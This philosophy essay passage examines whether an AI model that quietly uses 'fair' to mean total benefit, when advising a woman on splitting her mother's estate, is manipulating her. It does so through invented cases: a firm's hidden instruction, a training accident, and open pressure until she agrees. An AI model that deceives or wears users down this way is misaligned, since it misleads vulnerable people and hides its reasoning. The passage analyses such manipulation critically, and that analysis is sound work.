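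A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly an assistant might influence the way people use "fair". Let x be how far a typical user has adopted the revised sense of the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In each round, every user moves to a weighted average of the usage around her, giving a weight of 0.2 to an assistant that always uses the revised sense and 0.8 to other users. If everyone starts at 0, x is 0.2 after one round, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 after two and about 0.67 after five, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue. Users converge on the revised sense even though they give most weight to one another, because the assistant is the only participant whose usage never changes. If users also give a weight of 0.2 to a source that always uses the ordinary sense, such as a dictionary, and 0.6 to one another, x settles where x = 0.2 + 0.6x, which is 0.5.

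Unlike the assistant in the calculation, real assistants often give way to a user who objects. But the correction doesn't normally reach the next user, so treating the assistant as fixed across users is fairly realistic. The calculation also assumes that users pick up the revised sense. A user who misses it completely keeps her old standard and acquires a false belief instead.

Kazankov and Yi use the term "linguistic imposter" for a systematic misuse of an expression that the speaker mistakes for its conventional use, at least partly because she misunderstands what it means. One of their examples is "grooming". Experts use it for building a relationship with a child to exploit or abuse the child, but since 2020 many people have applied it to school lessons about sexual orientation and gender identity. Kazankov and Yi call such misuses covert because the speaker doesn't notice them, whereas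 the assistant's use of "fair" is covert because the listener doesn't notice it.

Their definition excludes someone who understands the word but has a fact wrong. They imagine Alex, who knows what "grooming" means but falsely believes that teachers use these lessons as a pretext for abusing children. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it called the equal split fair because it wrongly thought the brother had shared the caring.

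People who misuse a word unwittingly may be following someone who misuses it deliberately. Kazankov and Yi quote the activist Christopher Rufo, who wrote in 2021 that he and his allies would "recodify" the term "critical race theory" to cover a range of unpopular ideas. Many people who now use the term that way don't realise they are misusing it. An assistant with a hidden instruction from the estate firm would be in a similar position to these people, and the firm would be in Rufo's position. If the assistant had instead picked up its sense of the word from training data, nobody would be in Rufo's position.

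The comparison is imperfect because an imposter must misunderstand a word, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot understands or misunderstands anything. Hijacking is a closer parallel in one respect, since Anderson defines it by the effects of a pattern of use, not by what the speaker thinks. But it applies only to words that marginalised groups need, and everyone uses "fair". Users can be imposters in the full sense. The woman would be one if she came to believe that "fair" had always meant whatever does the most good, and kept using it that way with her relatives.

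Kazankov and Yi set out two opposing views on whether enough misuse would eventually change a word's meaning. On the first, a word means what it means to the people most speakers defer to, so Rufo could change its meaning by persuading most speakers to defer to him. On the second, everyone ultimately defers to those who know most about the subject, so he could not change it however many people he confused. The second view is plausible for "oolong" but less so for "fair", which has no generally recognised experts. An assistant that millions of people consulted might therefore help to change what "fair" means in English. If the change were complete, listeners would expect the new sense, and it would no longer be a revised one.

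### The same use in many private conversations

In a public dispute such as the one on WFAN, listeners can help whichever side is losing. If one caller had failed to notice how the host was using "athlete", another might have rung in to object, and everyone would have heard. Once the press had published the torture memoranda, outside lawyers could criticise the definition in public. But when the woman asks her assistant about the estate, nobody else is listening. A thousand other people may ask similar questions that week and receive "fair" in the same revised sense. If one of them notices and objects, the assistant may well give way, but the other 999 will not hear about it. None of them can see that the answers form a pattern, since one odd answer looks like an isolated mistake. Only someone who can compare many conversations could discover the pattern, such as the developer or a researcher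 who asks the assistant the same question many times.

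## Whether an unflagged change of sense is manipulative

Whether the assistant in the estate example manipulates the woman depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute, and on how the assistant came to use "fair" to mean total benefit. Three invented versions of the example show how much the second point matters.

In the hidden instruction case, a firm that administers estates has told its assistant to use "fair" to mean whatever produces the greatest total benefit, which usually favours the equal splits that the firm can process quickest. The firm has also told it to answer vaguely if a customer asks what the word means. In the training accident case, the assistant picked up the same sense from economics textbooks, and nobody chose it or knows about it. In the open pressure case, the firm has the assistant announce that it uses "fair" in this sense. When the woman says that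 she doesn't mean this by the word, the assistant replies that reasonable people use it this way and that her brother will be hurt if she holds out, and it keeps pressing her until she agrees.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of digital technology, hold that manipulation is hidden influence. By their definition, the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. They add that, strictly speaking, a manipulator has succeeded only if the target remains unaware. Klenk (2021) quotes and criticises their definition in *(Online) manipulation*.

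The hidden instruction satisfies both parts of the definition. The woman knows that the assistant's advice is influencing her, but she doesn't know that part of the influence comes from a change in the sense of "fair". If she asked about the word, she would get a vague reply. If the firm had let the assistant answer honestly, one question would have exposed the change, so the second part would arguably fail, even though she had no reason to ask. This looks like a weakness in the definition, since an influence that people could easily uncover may still work on everyone who sees no need to look.

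The training accident satisfies the first part too, and perhaps the second, because the assistant may be unable to report accurately how it uses the word. Klenk notices that the definition leaves room for unintentional manipulation, since it doesn't mention intention. He thinks this can't be right and reads the definition as requiring someone to hide the influence on purpose, so on his reading the accident isn't manipulation. The open pressure isn't manipulation on either reading, because the assistant has told her what it means and she can see what it is doing.

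One attraction of defining manipulation as hidden influence is that it separates manipulation from coercion. If a person sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Unless manipulation is hidden, it seems to be no different from one of these two cases.

Klenk nevertheless thinks that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels guilty and cancels. Mike need not hide anything from her. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that he will get a promotion instead of her.

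Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the wrong person. A car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in this car. If the buyer sees through it, the definition does not count this as manipulation, even though the salesman does the same thing whether or not the buyer is fooled. Klenk thinks the definition would also make victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Counting attempts as manipulation would avoid these results, but he notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that option.

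The objection applies to the hidden instruction. If one of the firm's customers is an economist who recognises at once which sense of "fair" is being used, the firm has manipulated the woman but not him. That may reasonably describe what happened to each of them, but it describes the firm's conduct poorly, because the firm treated them identically.

### Careless influence

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. This disregard need not be conscious. It means that he would have chosen the method even if it had not shown her those reasons.

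The first condition requires an aim, so a "careless" manipulator does not act by accident. He can be very careful about getting what he wants, and he may even care whether the other person has good reasons to do it. Parents, for example, often know that their child has a reason to do as they ask, but use whatever method works. Klenk counts this as manipulative but suspects that it is often permissible. He uses "manipulative" as a description and treats whether the action was wrong as a separate question.

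One reason for the woman to accept an equal split is that it would do the most good in total. The assistant could have told her this, but its answer, "Yes, it is fair," conceals it. The firm chose the word "fair" because it gets estates settled quickly. By Klenk's definition, the hidden instruction is manipulative. It would still be manipulative if the economist saw through it, or if the firm sincerely believed that equal splits were best for families but didn't care whether its customers understood why.

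Klenk suggests testing a product by asking what its designers would have done in other circumstances. His example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if the reminders gave users no insight into why they should meditate. (The published paper reverses the test's answers here, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the definition.) The firm in the estate example clearly fails the test.

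The open pressure is harder to classify. When the assistant announces its sense of "fair", it reveals the reason for an equal split. Her brother's feelings may also be a reason, so mentioning them isn't automatically manipulative. But the firm has told the assistant to continue until she agrees, and would have done so whether or not the pressure helped her understand anything. That makes the pressure manipulative, though the announcement was not. If the assistant had kept offering arguments because its designers wanted her to understand them, the arguments would not be manipulative under Klenk's definition, however tiresome she found them.

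In the training accident, no human being aims to get her to accept the split by calling it fair, so the question is whether the assistant does. If it has no aims, the first condition isn't met. If it does have aims, Klenk doubts that they could include revealing reasons, because he doubts that any machine can aim to do that. He cites a 2018 book's claim that most AI systems cannot comprehend causality, let alone what it is for something to be a reason. This is weaker support now that language models can readily list the reasons for an answer, although it remains open whether they understand them. If Klenk were right, an assistant with aims would act manipulatively whenever it tried to influence anyone, even with a complete and honest explanation. So if the assistant has no aims, or if it has aims and Klenk is right, the verdict doesn't depend on the change of sense.

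### Intentional trickery

Robert Noggle, in his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that a person's mind can meet or fall short of certain standards. Her beliefs should be true, her attention should be on what is relevant, her desires should fit her reasons, and her emotions should suit the situation. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards he himself accepts for her. A person who teaches a falsehood that he believes is therefore not manipulating his pupil, because he is trying to improve the pupil's beliefs.

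On Noggle's account, manipulation lies in the intention to lead someone astray, whether or not the attempt succeeds or is hidden. In Barnhill's example, Janice's father, Mike, thinks it is appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents. He is trying to give her a feeling he considers correct, so by Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating her, although Klenk says he is.

The firm behind the hidden instruction tricked the woman, even though an equal split may well be fair in the ordinary sense too. It meant her to believe that someone had considered her six years of caring, which it knew was false, and to stop thinking about whether those years mattered. It would not have been trickery if the firm's staff had sincerely thought that everybody used "fair" to refer to total benefit.

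The training accident isn't a trick, because no one intended it. The open pressure is only partly trickery. Making the woman feel guilty about her brother is a trick if the firm thinks she has nothing to feel guilty about, even though she can see exactly what the assistant is doing. Telling her that reasonable people use "fair" for total benefit is a trick if the firm knows that many reasonable people don't. The firm would merely be overbearing if it believed everything the assistant said and thought her guilt appropriate.

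### Sovereignty over one's own beliefs

Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, makes a related complaint without offering a definition of manipulation. Her subject is conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts, when its aim is to change how other people draw inferences and what they notice. She objects to a practice that she calls paternalistic cognitive engineering, which has three features:

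- Someone deliberately shapes how a person forms beliefs, relying on assumptions about how her mind works, and she could reasonably regard this as violating her sovereignty over her own beliefs.
- The engineer does not consult her, which means that he either doesn't ask her or asks and then doesn't listen.
- The aim is to improve her thinking.

One of Kitsik's examples is a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation and tells him that the chance of survival is 99%, because the doctor thinks this will persuade him better than mentioning a 1% chance of dying. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that such framing gives the patient a reason, because he will take it as a recommendation. Kitsik replies that the patient could still object to how much control the doctor exercised over his decision, since the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and explained why. She says "could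 reasonably regard" because people differ over how much influence they mind, and she thinks that several attitudes are reasonable. But some complaints are not reasonable, such as that of someone who feels intruded upon when a friend politely argues with his politics.

The firm wants to save time, not to improve the woman's thinking, so the hidden instruction falls outside Kitsik's definition. Kitsik sets selfish engineering aside because its faults are more obvious. But it would be odd if the woman's sovereignty protected her only against people who meant well, so the complaint plausibly extends to the firm.

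Suppose instead that a charity runs the assistant, hoping that families who hear "fair" used to mean total benefit will pay more attention to need. The complaint clearly applies here. According to Kitsik, explicit persuasion can count as available even when it is slower, costlier and less effective, and in this case it would take only a sentence.

The complaint is a reason against such a project, but other reasons may outweigh it. Kitsik thinks activists are probably justified in using social pressure against metaphors that compare a defeat at soccer to rape, because the metaphors spread clearly false and harmful beliefs about rape. She is less convinced by an imagined campaign to change the meaning of gender terms so that people notice inequality more, since people can reasonably disagree about which aspects of gender deserve attention. The charity's project is more like the campaign, because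 people also reasonably disagree about how much need should count in dividing an estate.

The complaint doesn't apply to the training accident, because nobody shaped the woman's beliefs deliberately. In the open pressure case, the assistant tells her what it is doing but doesn't listen to her answer, so it hasn't consulted her in Kitsik's sense. Her complaint is that it tries to wear her down, and she would have no complaint of this kind if it only gave her arguments.

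### Why the verdicts differ

The last row of the results table shows whether Kitsik's complaint applies, which is not quite the same as whether there was manipulation.

| | Hidden instruction | Training accident | Open pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** | Yes, if the woman doesn't notice | Possibly, unless someone must hide the influence on purpose | No |
| **Careless influence** | Yes | No, unless the assistant itself has aims | Yes, if the firm didn't care whether the pressure showed her any reasons |
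| **Intentional trickery** | Yes | No | Only where the firm tries to cause a belief or feeling that it thinks mistaken |
| **Sovereignty** | Yes, if the complaint extends to selfish motives | No | Yes, with the same extension, unless the assistant only offers arguments |

The hidden instruction is objectionable on all four accounts, though for different reasons, and on Kitsik's only if the complaint is extended. The accounts differ on the other two versions mainly because the first depends on what the woman can see, while the others depend on what somebody is trying to do to her. The training accident looks the same to her as the hidden instruction. If manipulation is something that happens to a listener, it is hard to see why one would be manipulative and the other not.

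But calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism of how he behaved, and in the training accident nobody acted manipulatively. So it seems better to say that manipulation requires an aim, and that the accident misled the woman without manipulating her. Klenk himself thinks philosophers need a separate account of being manipulated, as opposed to acting manipulatively, and such an account might give her a stronger claim to have been manipulated.

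An accidental change of sense can turn into something worse even if the assistant's answers stay the same. Suppose the developer discovers how the assistant uses "fair" and leaves it alone because customers like hearing that their plans are fair. The developer now aims to please them by a method it would keep whether or not that method showed them any reasons. If pleasing them involves making them feel reassured about their decisions, this is careless influence. It may also be trickery if the developer knows what the customers wrongly believe and wants them to keep believing it.

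European law gives some weight to effects as well as intentions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat misleading information as a deceptive technique if its objective or effect is to deceive, and include financial loss among the possible harms. The hidden instruction might meet these conditions, but a regulator would have to show that the woman would have refused an equal split if she had known what "fair" meant, and that she lost a significant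 amount by accepting it. The training accident would be harder to prohibit because of the word "purposefully", although the references to effects leave some room for argument. In the case of open pressure, the woman knew the sense of the word, so a complaint would have to rest on the pressure. A hidden change of sense could therefore be part of a prohibited practice, but would not be enough by itself.

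### The defence from disruption

Some philosophers defend using words in new senses without saying so. Kitsik mentions Rachel Sterken, who recommends talking as if a word already had the meaning one wants it to have. In one of Sterken's examples, Amanda has adopted the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of a woman as, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take to be female. Amanda tells her friend Beau, "We need to get rid of women," meaning that we should end the subordination. Beau uses the word in the ordinary way and is horrified. Sterken thinks his horror is useful because it makes him stop and think, and he may then consider what "woman" means and whether it should mean something else.

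Sterken accepts that this has drawbacks. A reformer cannot follow a word's existing conventions while changing them, so Amanda is breaking a rule of the language she shares with Beau. She knows he will think she is saying something false, and Sterken allows that her remark may count as misleading or even as a lie. Other people may repeat it without knowing what she meant. Sterken thinks the benefits can outweigh these drawbacks if the reformer has good reason to expect a fair chance of success and isn't seriously damaging the language. She describes such reformers as playing a long game. Amanda intends Beau to look back on the conversation eventually and see what she meant, much as a teacher may tell students a simplified falsehood to help them eventually understand something difficult.

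Amanda's use of "woman" is covert at first, since Beau misses her sense, but it achieves nothing that Sterken values unless he later realises that she meant something unusual. The same is true of Sterken's other examples. When babies began to wear outfits printed with "I love my mommies", readers who had assumed that a child has one mother had to notice that the phrase referred to two. Sterken's argument therefore supports unflagged uses that listeners notice, and covert uses only if listeners notice them later.

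"Yes, it is fair" is unlikely to lead to a second stage, because the answer doesn't horrify the woman or conflict with anything she knows about the assistant. In the hidden instruction case, the firm intends her never to find out, and in the training accident case, nobody intends anything. Even if she later has second thoughts, she may already have signed away part of her inheritance, whereas Beau loses little by being confused about Amanda for a week.

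An assistant could follow Sterken's advice more closely by telling the woman that it would be unfair for her to receive more than her brother, expecting her to protest, and then explaining what it meant. If the designers chose this opening because it would lead her to see the reasons for an equal split, they would not be manipulating her on Klenk's account. Kitsik's complaint would still apply, because they could have had the assistant give her the reasons at the start. That complaint is persuasive here because the woman has recently lost her mother and wants help with a decision, and the assistant can help her without startling her.

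Elizabeth Cantalamessa defends a related practice, which she calls conceptual activism, in connection with disability studies. Writers in that field often use "disabled" for what society does to people whose bodies differ from the norm. A wheelchair user who says "the stairs disable me" uses the word this way without announcing it. Few listeners will miss the change, because stairs don't disable anyone in the ordinary sense. They may disagree with her, ask what she means, or start to think differently about stairs. If this is a fair example of conceptual activism, her defense of the practice also doesn't support changes of sense that are meant to go unnoticed.

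### Ordinary shifts and neutral senses

Another defence of unflagged changes of sense is that everybody makes them. Sterken notes that people constantly introduce slang, reclaim insults and say things like "girls are tough", which can be a way of saying what girls ought to be. She concludes that such interventions are as normal a part of language as other disruptive practices, such as lying. But the comparison with lying weakens the defence, since the fact that people often lie doesn't excuse a lie.

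Because these shifts are common, listeners learn to follow them. Someone who hears that Italy is boot-shaped, for example, doesn't come away with a false belief about its coastline. Friends also know each other's habits of speech, so most changes of sense are harmless. But this does little to help the woman, who may never have consulted the assistant before and whose question made the ordinary sense the obvious one.

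The claim that "fair" has no neutral sense is harder to answer. Whatever the assistant means by the word, it favours one standard over others, so it may seem arbitrary to blame it for favouring total benefit. Defenders of nudges, which steer choices without forcing them, make a similar point about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. Kitsik considers the parallel argument about concepts, that if well-meaning engineers don't shape them, chance or somebody worse will. She replies that the engineers can instead explain how concepts influence thought and offer their own proposals with reasons. Likewise, the assistant has to use some sense of "fair" if it uses the word, but it can tell the woman which one.

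The argument is much stronger when nothing in a question suggests a particular standard, as when a stranger asks about equal splits without describing the family. The assistant's failure to say which standard it is using may then be unhelpful, but calling it manipulative would be an exaggeration.

Both defences also treat the assistant as one speaker among many. If Amanda's friends dislike her use of "woman", they can ignore it, and most attempts to change a word fail for that reason. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that this difficulty is worth preserving, because anyone who could quickly get a whole society to take up new concepts would have a power that conflicts with liberal democracy. An assistant that millions of people consult would not have quite that power, since they could still reject a change in a word's meaning if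 they noticed it, but they are less likely to notice a covert one.

### The case for plain language

Flanigan and Davis (2022) argue in the draft paper *Plain Language Politics* that political reformers should generally use words in senses that their listeners share. They criticize ameliorative analysis, which means revising a concept to serve a moral or political purpose. They give the example of an activist who calls buying a house "racist" because it does nothing to undermine segregation, although his listeners use the word for prejudice or deliberate discrimination.

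They think this practice is counterproductive because people resist ideas they associate with political opponents, and react badly when a broader definition suddenly makes them guilty of something. They also think it is inegalitarian, because the people who promote new definitions are mostly highly educated and the people they correct mostly aren't. In one of their examples, James keeps correcting the way Betty talks about immigrants and transgender women. She stops using the words he dislikes, but her opinions don't change. James thinks he has persuaded her and never learns what she believes.

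Flanigan and Davis's third objection is that the practice is disrespectful. The reformer treats a person who disagrees about policy as if she didn't understand a word. Flanigan and Davis call this gaslighting, because it leads her to doubt her competence in her own language. The charge fits the open pressure better than the hidden instruction, which gives the woman no reason to doubt herself. Under open pressure, she knows what she means by "fair", but the assistant suggests that reasonable people mean something else.

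Much of their evidence about backlash comes from research on political polarisation, which they use to predict how people will react to new definitions. That research doesn't directly compare arguments that use a revised word with arguments that avoid it. The prediction is plausible for slogans in a divided country, but it has little bearing on a private conversation about a will, where the woman doesn't see the assistant as a political opponent. The objection about inequality applies more easily to that conversation, since a company that sets the sense of a word for its customers has far more influence over its use than any one customer does.

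Flanigan and Davis propose four steps for putting a disputed claim into plain language, which are easy to apply to the estate:

1. Identify the disputed concept, which here is fairness.
2. Stop using it.
3. Replace it with terms that both sides understand in the same way. The assistant could say that an equal split would do the most good in total, and that this takes no account of who looked after the mother.
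4. State any moral judgment openly. If the assistant thinks that she should accept an equal split anyway, it can say so.

An answer of this kind would hide nothing, and it would give her reasons both for an equal split and for hesitating. The third step is harder when the two sides don't agree on any neutral terms. Flanigan and Davis translate the claim that racism is power plus prejudice as the view that discrimination against straight white men isn't problematic. Many people who make the claim would reject that translation and would probably say that such discrimination can be wrong without being racism. A supposedly plain restatement can therefore misrepresent a view as badly as a slogan can.

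Flanigan and Davis concede that plain language has risks too, because the senses people already share may reflect old injustices. The hardest example for them is the campaign to have forced sex within marriage recognised as rape. They suggest that reformers could have left the word alone and defined forced sex by husbands as a new wrong, and point out that the rule preventing wives from owning property ended without any change to the concept of property. But a new name would have lacked the condemnation that "rape" already carried, which the reformers had good reason to want. *What's Wrong with Conceptual Amelioration* (2026) raises some of the same doubts as Flanigan and Davis, including the worry that reformers overstate how much new concepts contribute to social change, but still allows for revising concepts as part of criticising ideology.

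The marriage campaign shows that it can be right to press a revised sense of a value term on people who don't accept it, but not that it can be right to do so without their knowledge. Husbands and legislators who heard the campaigners say "rape" knew that the law used the word differently, so they could argue. The woman had no such chance, because the assistant's answer gave her no sign that it had changed the sense of the word.

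## What stating a proposed usage openly changes

Suppose the assistant in the invented estate example had been as open as the campaigners against marital rape and told the woman that by "fair" it meant whatever produces the greatest total benefit. She would have known what its answer meant, but she might still have had good reason to object to it.

### Proposing a usage and requiring one

Hansen, in *Metalinguistic Proposals*, classifies an open recommendation about a word as a kind of advice. He adapts an account of advice by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, and holds that a speaker makes such a proposal if she does the following:

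- She expresses the belief that it would be a good idea for the listener to use an expression in a particular way.
- She intends the listener to treat this belief, and any other reasons she gives, as a reason to use it that way.
- She intends the listener to think that she really holds the belief, and to adopt the use.

A proposal that meets these conditions is "felicitous", which means only that the speaker has made it properly. It is successful if the audience also adopts the use. In the early 1980s, a RAND Corporation expert recommended saying "keyboarding" instead of "typing", because managers associated typing with low-status secretarial work and might be more willing to learn keyboarding. The proposal was felicitous, but hardly anyone adopted it. In a collection of American English from 2015 to 2017, Hansen found 2,136 occurrences of "typing" and seven of "keyboarding".

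Proposals can be indirect. A commenter on a firearms website who disliked the terms "battle rifle" and "assault rifle" wrote, "Both are stupid. It's a rifle." He didn't announce a proposal, but his readers could tell which word he wanted them to use. By contrast, the firm that gave its assistant a hidden instruction about "fair" is not making a proposal to the woman, because it can't intend her to treat its view of the word as a reason while also intending her not to notice that view.

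Some speakers can do more than propose a usage. A journal editor can require contributors to use "they" as a gender-neutral pronoun, and the Academy of the Hebrew Language sets policies that bind Israeli government agencies. A speaker can require, forbid or permit a usage only with authority over the listener, but proposing one takes no such authority. In Hansen's view, every speaker is entitled to make proposals about words but not to have them accepted.

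If the assistant says, "In this conversation, 'fair' means whatever produces the greatest total benefit," this could be a stipulation, which the woman only has to understand; a proposal that she use the word the same way; or a requirement that she do so, which the assistant has no authority to impose. Unless the assistant makes clear which it is, she may think she has less choice than she does.

If an assistant has no intentions, it can't meet Hansen's conditions by itself. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) offers a way to assess its advice without settling whether it has a mind. The paper counts advice as a directive, an utterance that directs the listener to act, as when a medical app tells a user to seek therapy. A directive succeeds if it persuades the listener, but it is correct only if she has reason to pursue the goal it serves. The assistant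 might therefore persuade the woman to call an equal split fair and still be wrong to recommend it, if she has no reason to want the estate to do the most good in total.

### What the listener gains

Once the assistant has told the woman what it means by "fair", she can reject that usage. She can say that she won't call a division fair if it ignores her six years of caring. She can also ask why anyone should judge the division of an estate by total benefit. The bare answer "Yes, it is fair" gave her no reason to ask that.

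The woman and the assistant can each keep their own sense of "fair" and still understand each other. Hansen describes an experiment by the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996), in which two people, separated by a barrier, had to arrange matching sets of pictures in the same order. Pairs generally agreed on a name for each picture, and Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact. When one person's "docksider" puzzled his partner, they agreed on "pennyloafer" and kept to it. But one pair never agreed on a name for a picture of a dog. One of them called it a "red dog" and the other a "red lab" until the eighth and final round, and each still knew which picture the other meant.

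Perhaps most usefully, she can see that the assistant has not answered her question, which was whether an equal split would give her what she was due. Her opinion on that question should therefore not change, just as it did not change after the marked answer in the earlier probability calculation.

### Four ways of rewriting the reply

The assistant's original reply was "Yes, it is fair." The shortest way to make it more open is to add a hedge: "In a sense, yes, it is fair." This implies that "fair" has more than one sense, but the woman still doesn't know which one the assistant is using. She could ask, but people say "in a sense" so often that she may take it for mild doubt and conclude that the split is more or less fair.

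The hedge also gives the assistant a way to back out. If she complained later, it could point out that it had said only "in a sense". Hansen discusses a similar retreat by speakers who recommend a usage only to provoke an argument, or who deliberately leave it unclear whether they are proposing or provoking. If the audience objects, these speakers can claim they were joking.

A stipulation is clearer: "By 'fair' I mean whatever produces the greatest total benefit. In that sense, an equal split is fair." The woman can now set the answer aside and ask again using her own sense of "fair". But the assistant has not told her why total benefit should matter to her, or that her six years do not count under this definition.

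Stipulations are most useful when a word comes up repeatedly. A contract that defines "Products" once doesn't have to repeat a long description on every page. The assistant needs "fair" only once, so its stipulation doesn't shorten the answer. It could have left "fair" out and used about as many words to answer in the plain terms that Flanigan and Davis recommend.

A proposal with reasons takes longer: "I suggest we call a division fair here if it produces the greatest total benefit, because the money can still improve both your lives, while no division can give you back the six years. An equal split would then be fair. If you think your caring should count, you may not want to use the word this way."

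This gives the woman something to argue with. She might reply that employers owe wages even though wages don't give workers back their time either. The last sentence also makes it easy for her to decline. But she came for advice about her mother's estate and now has to discuss a word. A fluent argument for one sense of "fair" may also sway her more than a stipulation without an argument would.

The assistant could instead give separate answers: "If a fair division is one that does the most good in total, an equal split is fair, since you and your brother are about equally well off. If it is one that gives each of you what you are due, an equal split is probably not fair, because it gives you nothing for doing all the caring."

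This is the only one of the four replies that addresses her question. It gives her two conflicting verdicts, so she has to decide which standard matters to her, but that decision was already hers. The assistant says "probably" because it also has to judge what her caring entitles her to, which people disagree about. The assistant can't cover every sense of "fair" without making the reply long and confusing, so it should answer in the sense she most likely has in mind and add another only if there is a good reason to.

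| Reply | Words | States the sense | Gives a reason for using that sense | Answers her question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 7 | No | No | No |
| Stipulation | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| Proposal with reasons | 59 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate answers | 60 | Yes, for both | No | Yes |

For this woman, the separate answers are worth the extra length. The proposal would suit someone who had asked how people ought to think about fairness in families, since they would want to hear the case for a standard they hadn't considered.

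### Where openness falls short

A speaker can say openly which sense of a word they are using and still misdescribe that sense. Suppose the assistant had told the woman, "Strictly speaking, 'fair' means whatever produces the greatest total benefit." She would know which sense it was using, but she might conclude that she had misunderstood an English word and should correct herself.

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the US firearms industry's trade association, does something similar when it maintains that an assault rifle is a machine gun, a definition that excludes the semi-automatic rifles used in some mass shootings. It tells its readers that people who call an AR-15-style rifle an "assault weapon" either want to ban such rifles or don't understand them, and it asks readers to correct anyone who does this. California law, however, applies "assault weapon" to semi-automatic rifles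 with a detachable magazine and a pistol grip. Hansen points out that the association knows about this rival usage. The association is competing with the other side's proposal, although it presents its own as the correction of a mistake.

Claims about what people ordinarily say can also change what they say. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a driver who runs over a child's go-cart, and claimed that we should say the driver did it deliberately but not intentionally. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla (2015) found that ordinary speakers given the case without an explanation showed no clear preference between the two words, but that adding an explanation easily swayed them either way. Hansen infers that Austin was shaping how people describe the case rather than reporting it. An assistant that told the woman how people use "fair" could likewise change how she uses the word while appearing only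 to describe common usage.

Even an honest stipulation leaves the word's approving force in place. If Stevenson was right that this force is a habit, a single sentence will not break it, and "in that sense, an equal split is fair" will still sound like approval. Replacing the word with a neutral label is one way to check for this. If the assistant had called an equal split "type A", and explained that "type A" meant whatever produces the greatest total benefit, the woman would have learned the same fact without being reassured by it. A speaker who only wants to describe the split loses nothing by giving up "fair", so one who insists on keeping it probably wants the approval that comes with it.

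Wanting that is fine, but it needs its own defence. The campaigners could argue that forced sex within marriage deserved the condemnation that "rape" carried. To justify its use of "fair", the assistant would have to argue that total benefit deserves the approval people ordinarily give to fairness. A stipulation only specifies what the word means, so it can't give the woman that argument.

A speaker who is open about the sense she proposes can still hide her motive. She may want her listener to think she believes the usage is a good idea when she doesn't. The firm that administers estates, for example, could openly recommend judging them by total benefit "for the sake of the family" when it only wants to settle them quickly.

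The woman may also be unable to object, even when the assistant states its definition openly. When one speaker has power over the other, as the head chef had over the sous-chef, an open definition can be as hard to resist as a hidden one. The woman can ignore the assistant without penalty, but she may not know enough to see what its definition implies. "Whatever produces the greatest total benefit" sounds generous, and it takes some thought to realise that it gives no weight to past sacrifices. The assistant can help by stating what its definition excludes as well as what it includes.

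An announcement can also lose its effect later in the conversation. Suppose the woman reads the stipulation, asks a dozen questions about tax and probate, and then asks whether she could claim more than half. The assistant replies that this would be unfair to her brother. If it is still using "fair" in the stipulated sense, it means only that a larger share for her would do less good in total. If it has gone back to the ordinary sense, it is accusing her of wronging him without giving any grounds. She may have forgotten the stipulation by then, and even if she remembers it, she can't tell which sense the assistant means.

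People notice some broken agreements about words. Hansen cites an experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003) in which listeners took longer to process a new name for an object when it came from a partner who had already agreed on another name than when it came from someone new. But a speaker who shifts between two senses of "fair" keeps using the same word, so the listener has no new name to notice.

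### Whether language models keep to a stated definition

Researchers have mostly tested whether a language model follows a definition that someone else gives it. Their results are only indirect evidence about whether an assistant would keep to a definition it had announced itself.

*Conceptual engineering using large language models* describes an early test in which Allen used OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2023 to apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". These included the astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet" and Haslanger's definition of "woman". For each word, Allen took 100 examples from the open database Wikidata. GPT-4's answers matched the database in 96 to 98 of the 100, depending on the definition.

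These figures are weak evidence about redefinition, because Wikidata records people's sex or gender, whereas Haslanger's definition depends on social subordination. A model could have scored well by ignoring her definition and using the ordinary sense. When GPT-4, applying her definition, denied that two people in the database were women, Allen counted both answers as errors. GPT-4 had misread the definition in one case, but such an answer could in principle be correct under that definition.

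Newer models can follow a redefinition almost perfectly when it is stated and the question is simple. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that each gave a word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%. With the redefinitions removed, the two OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time.

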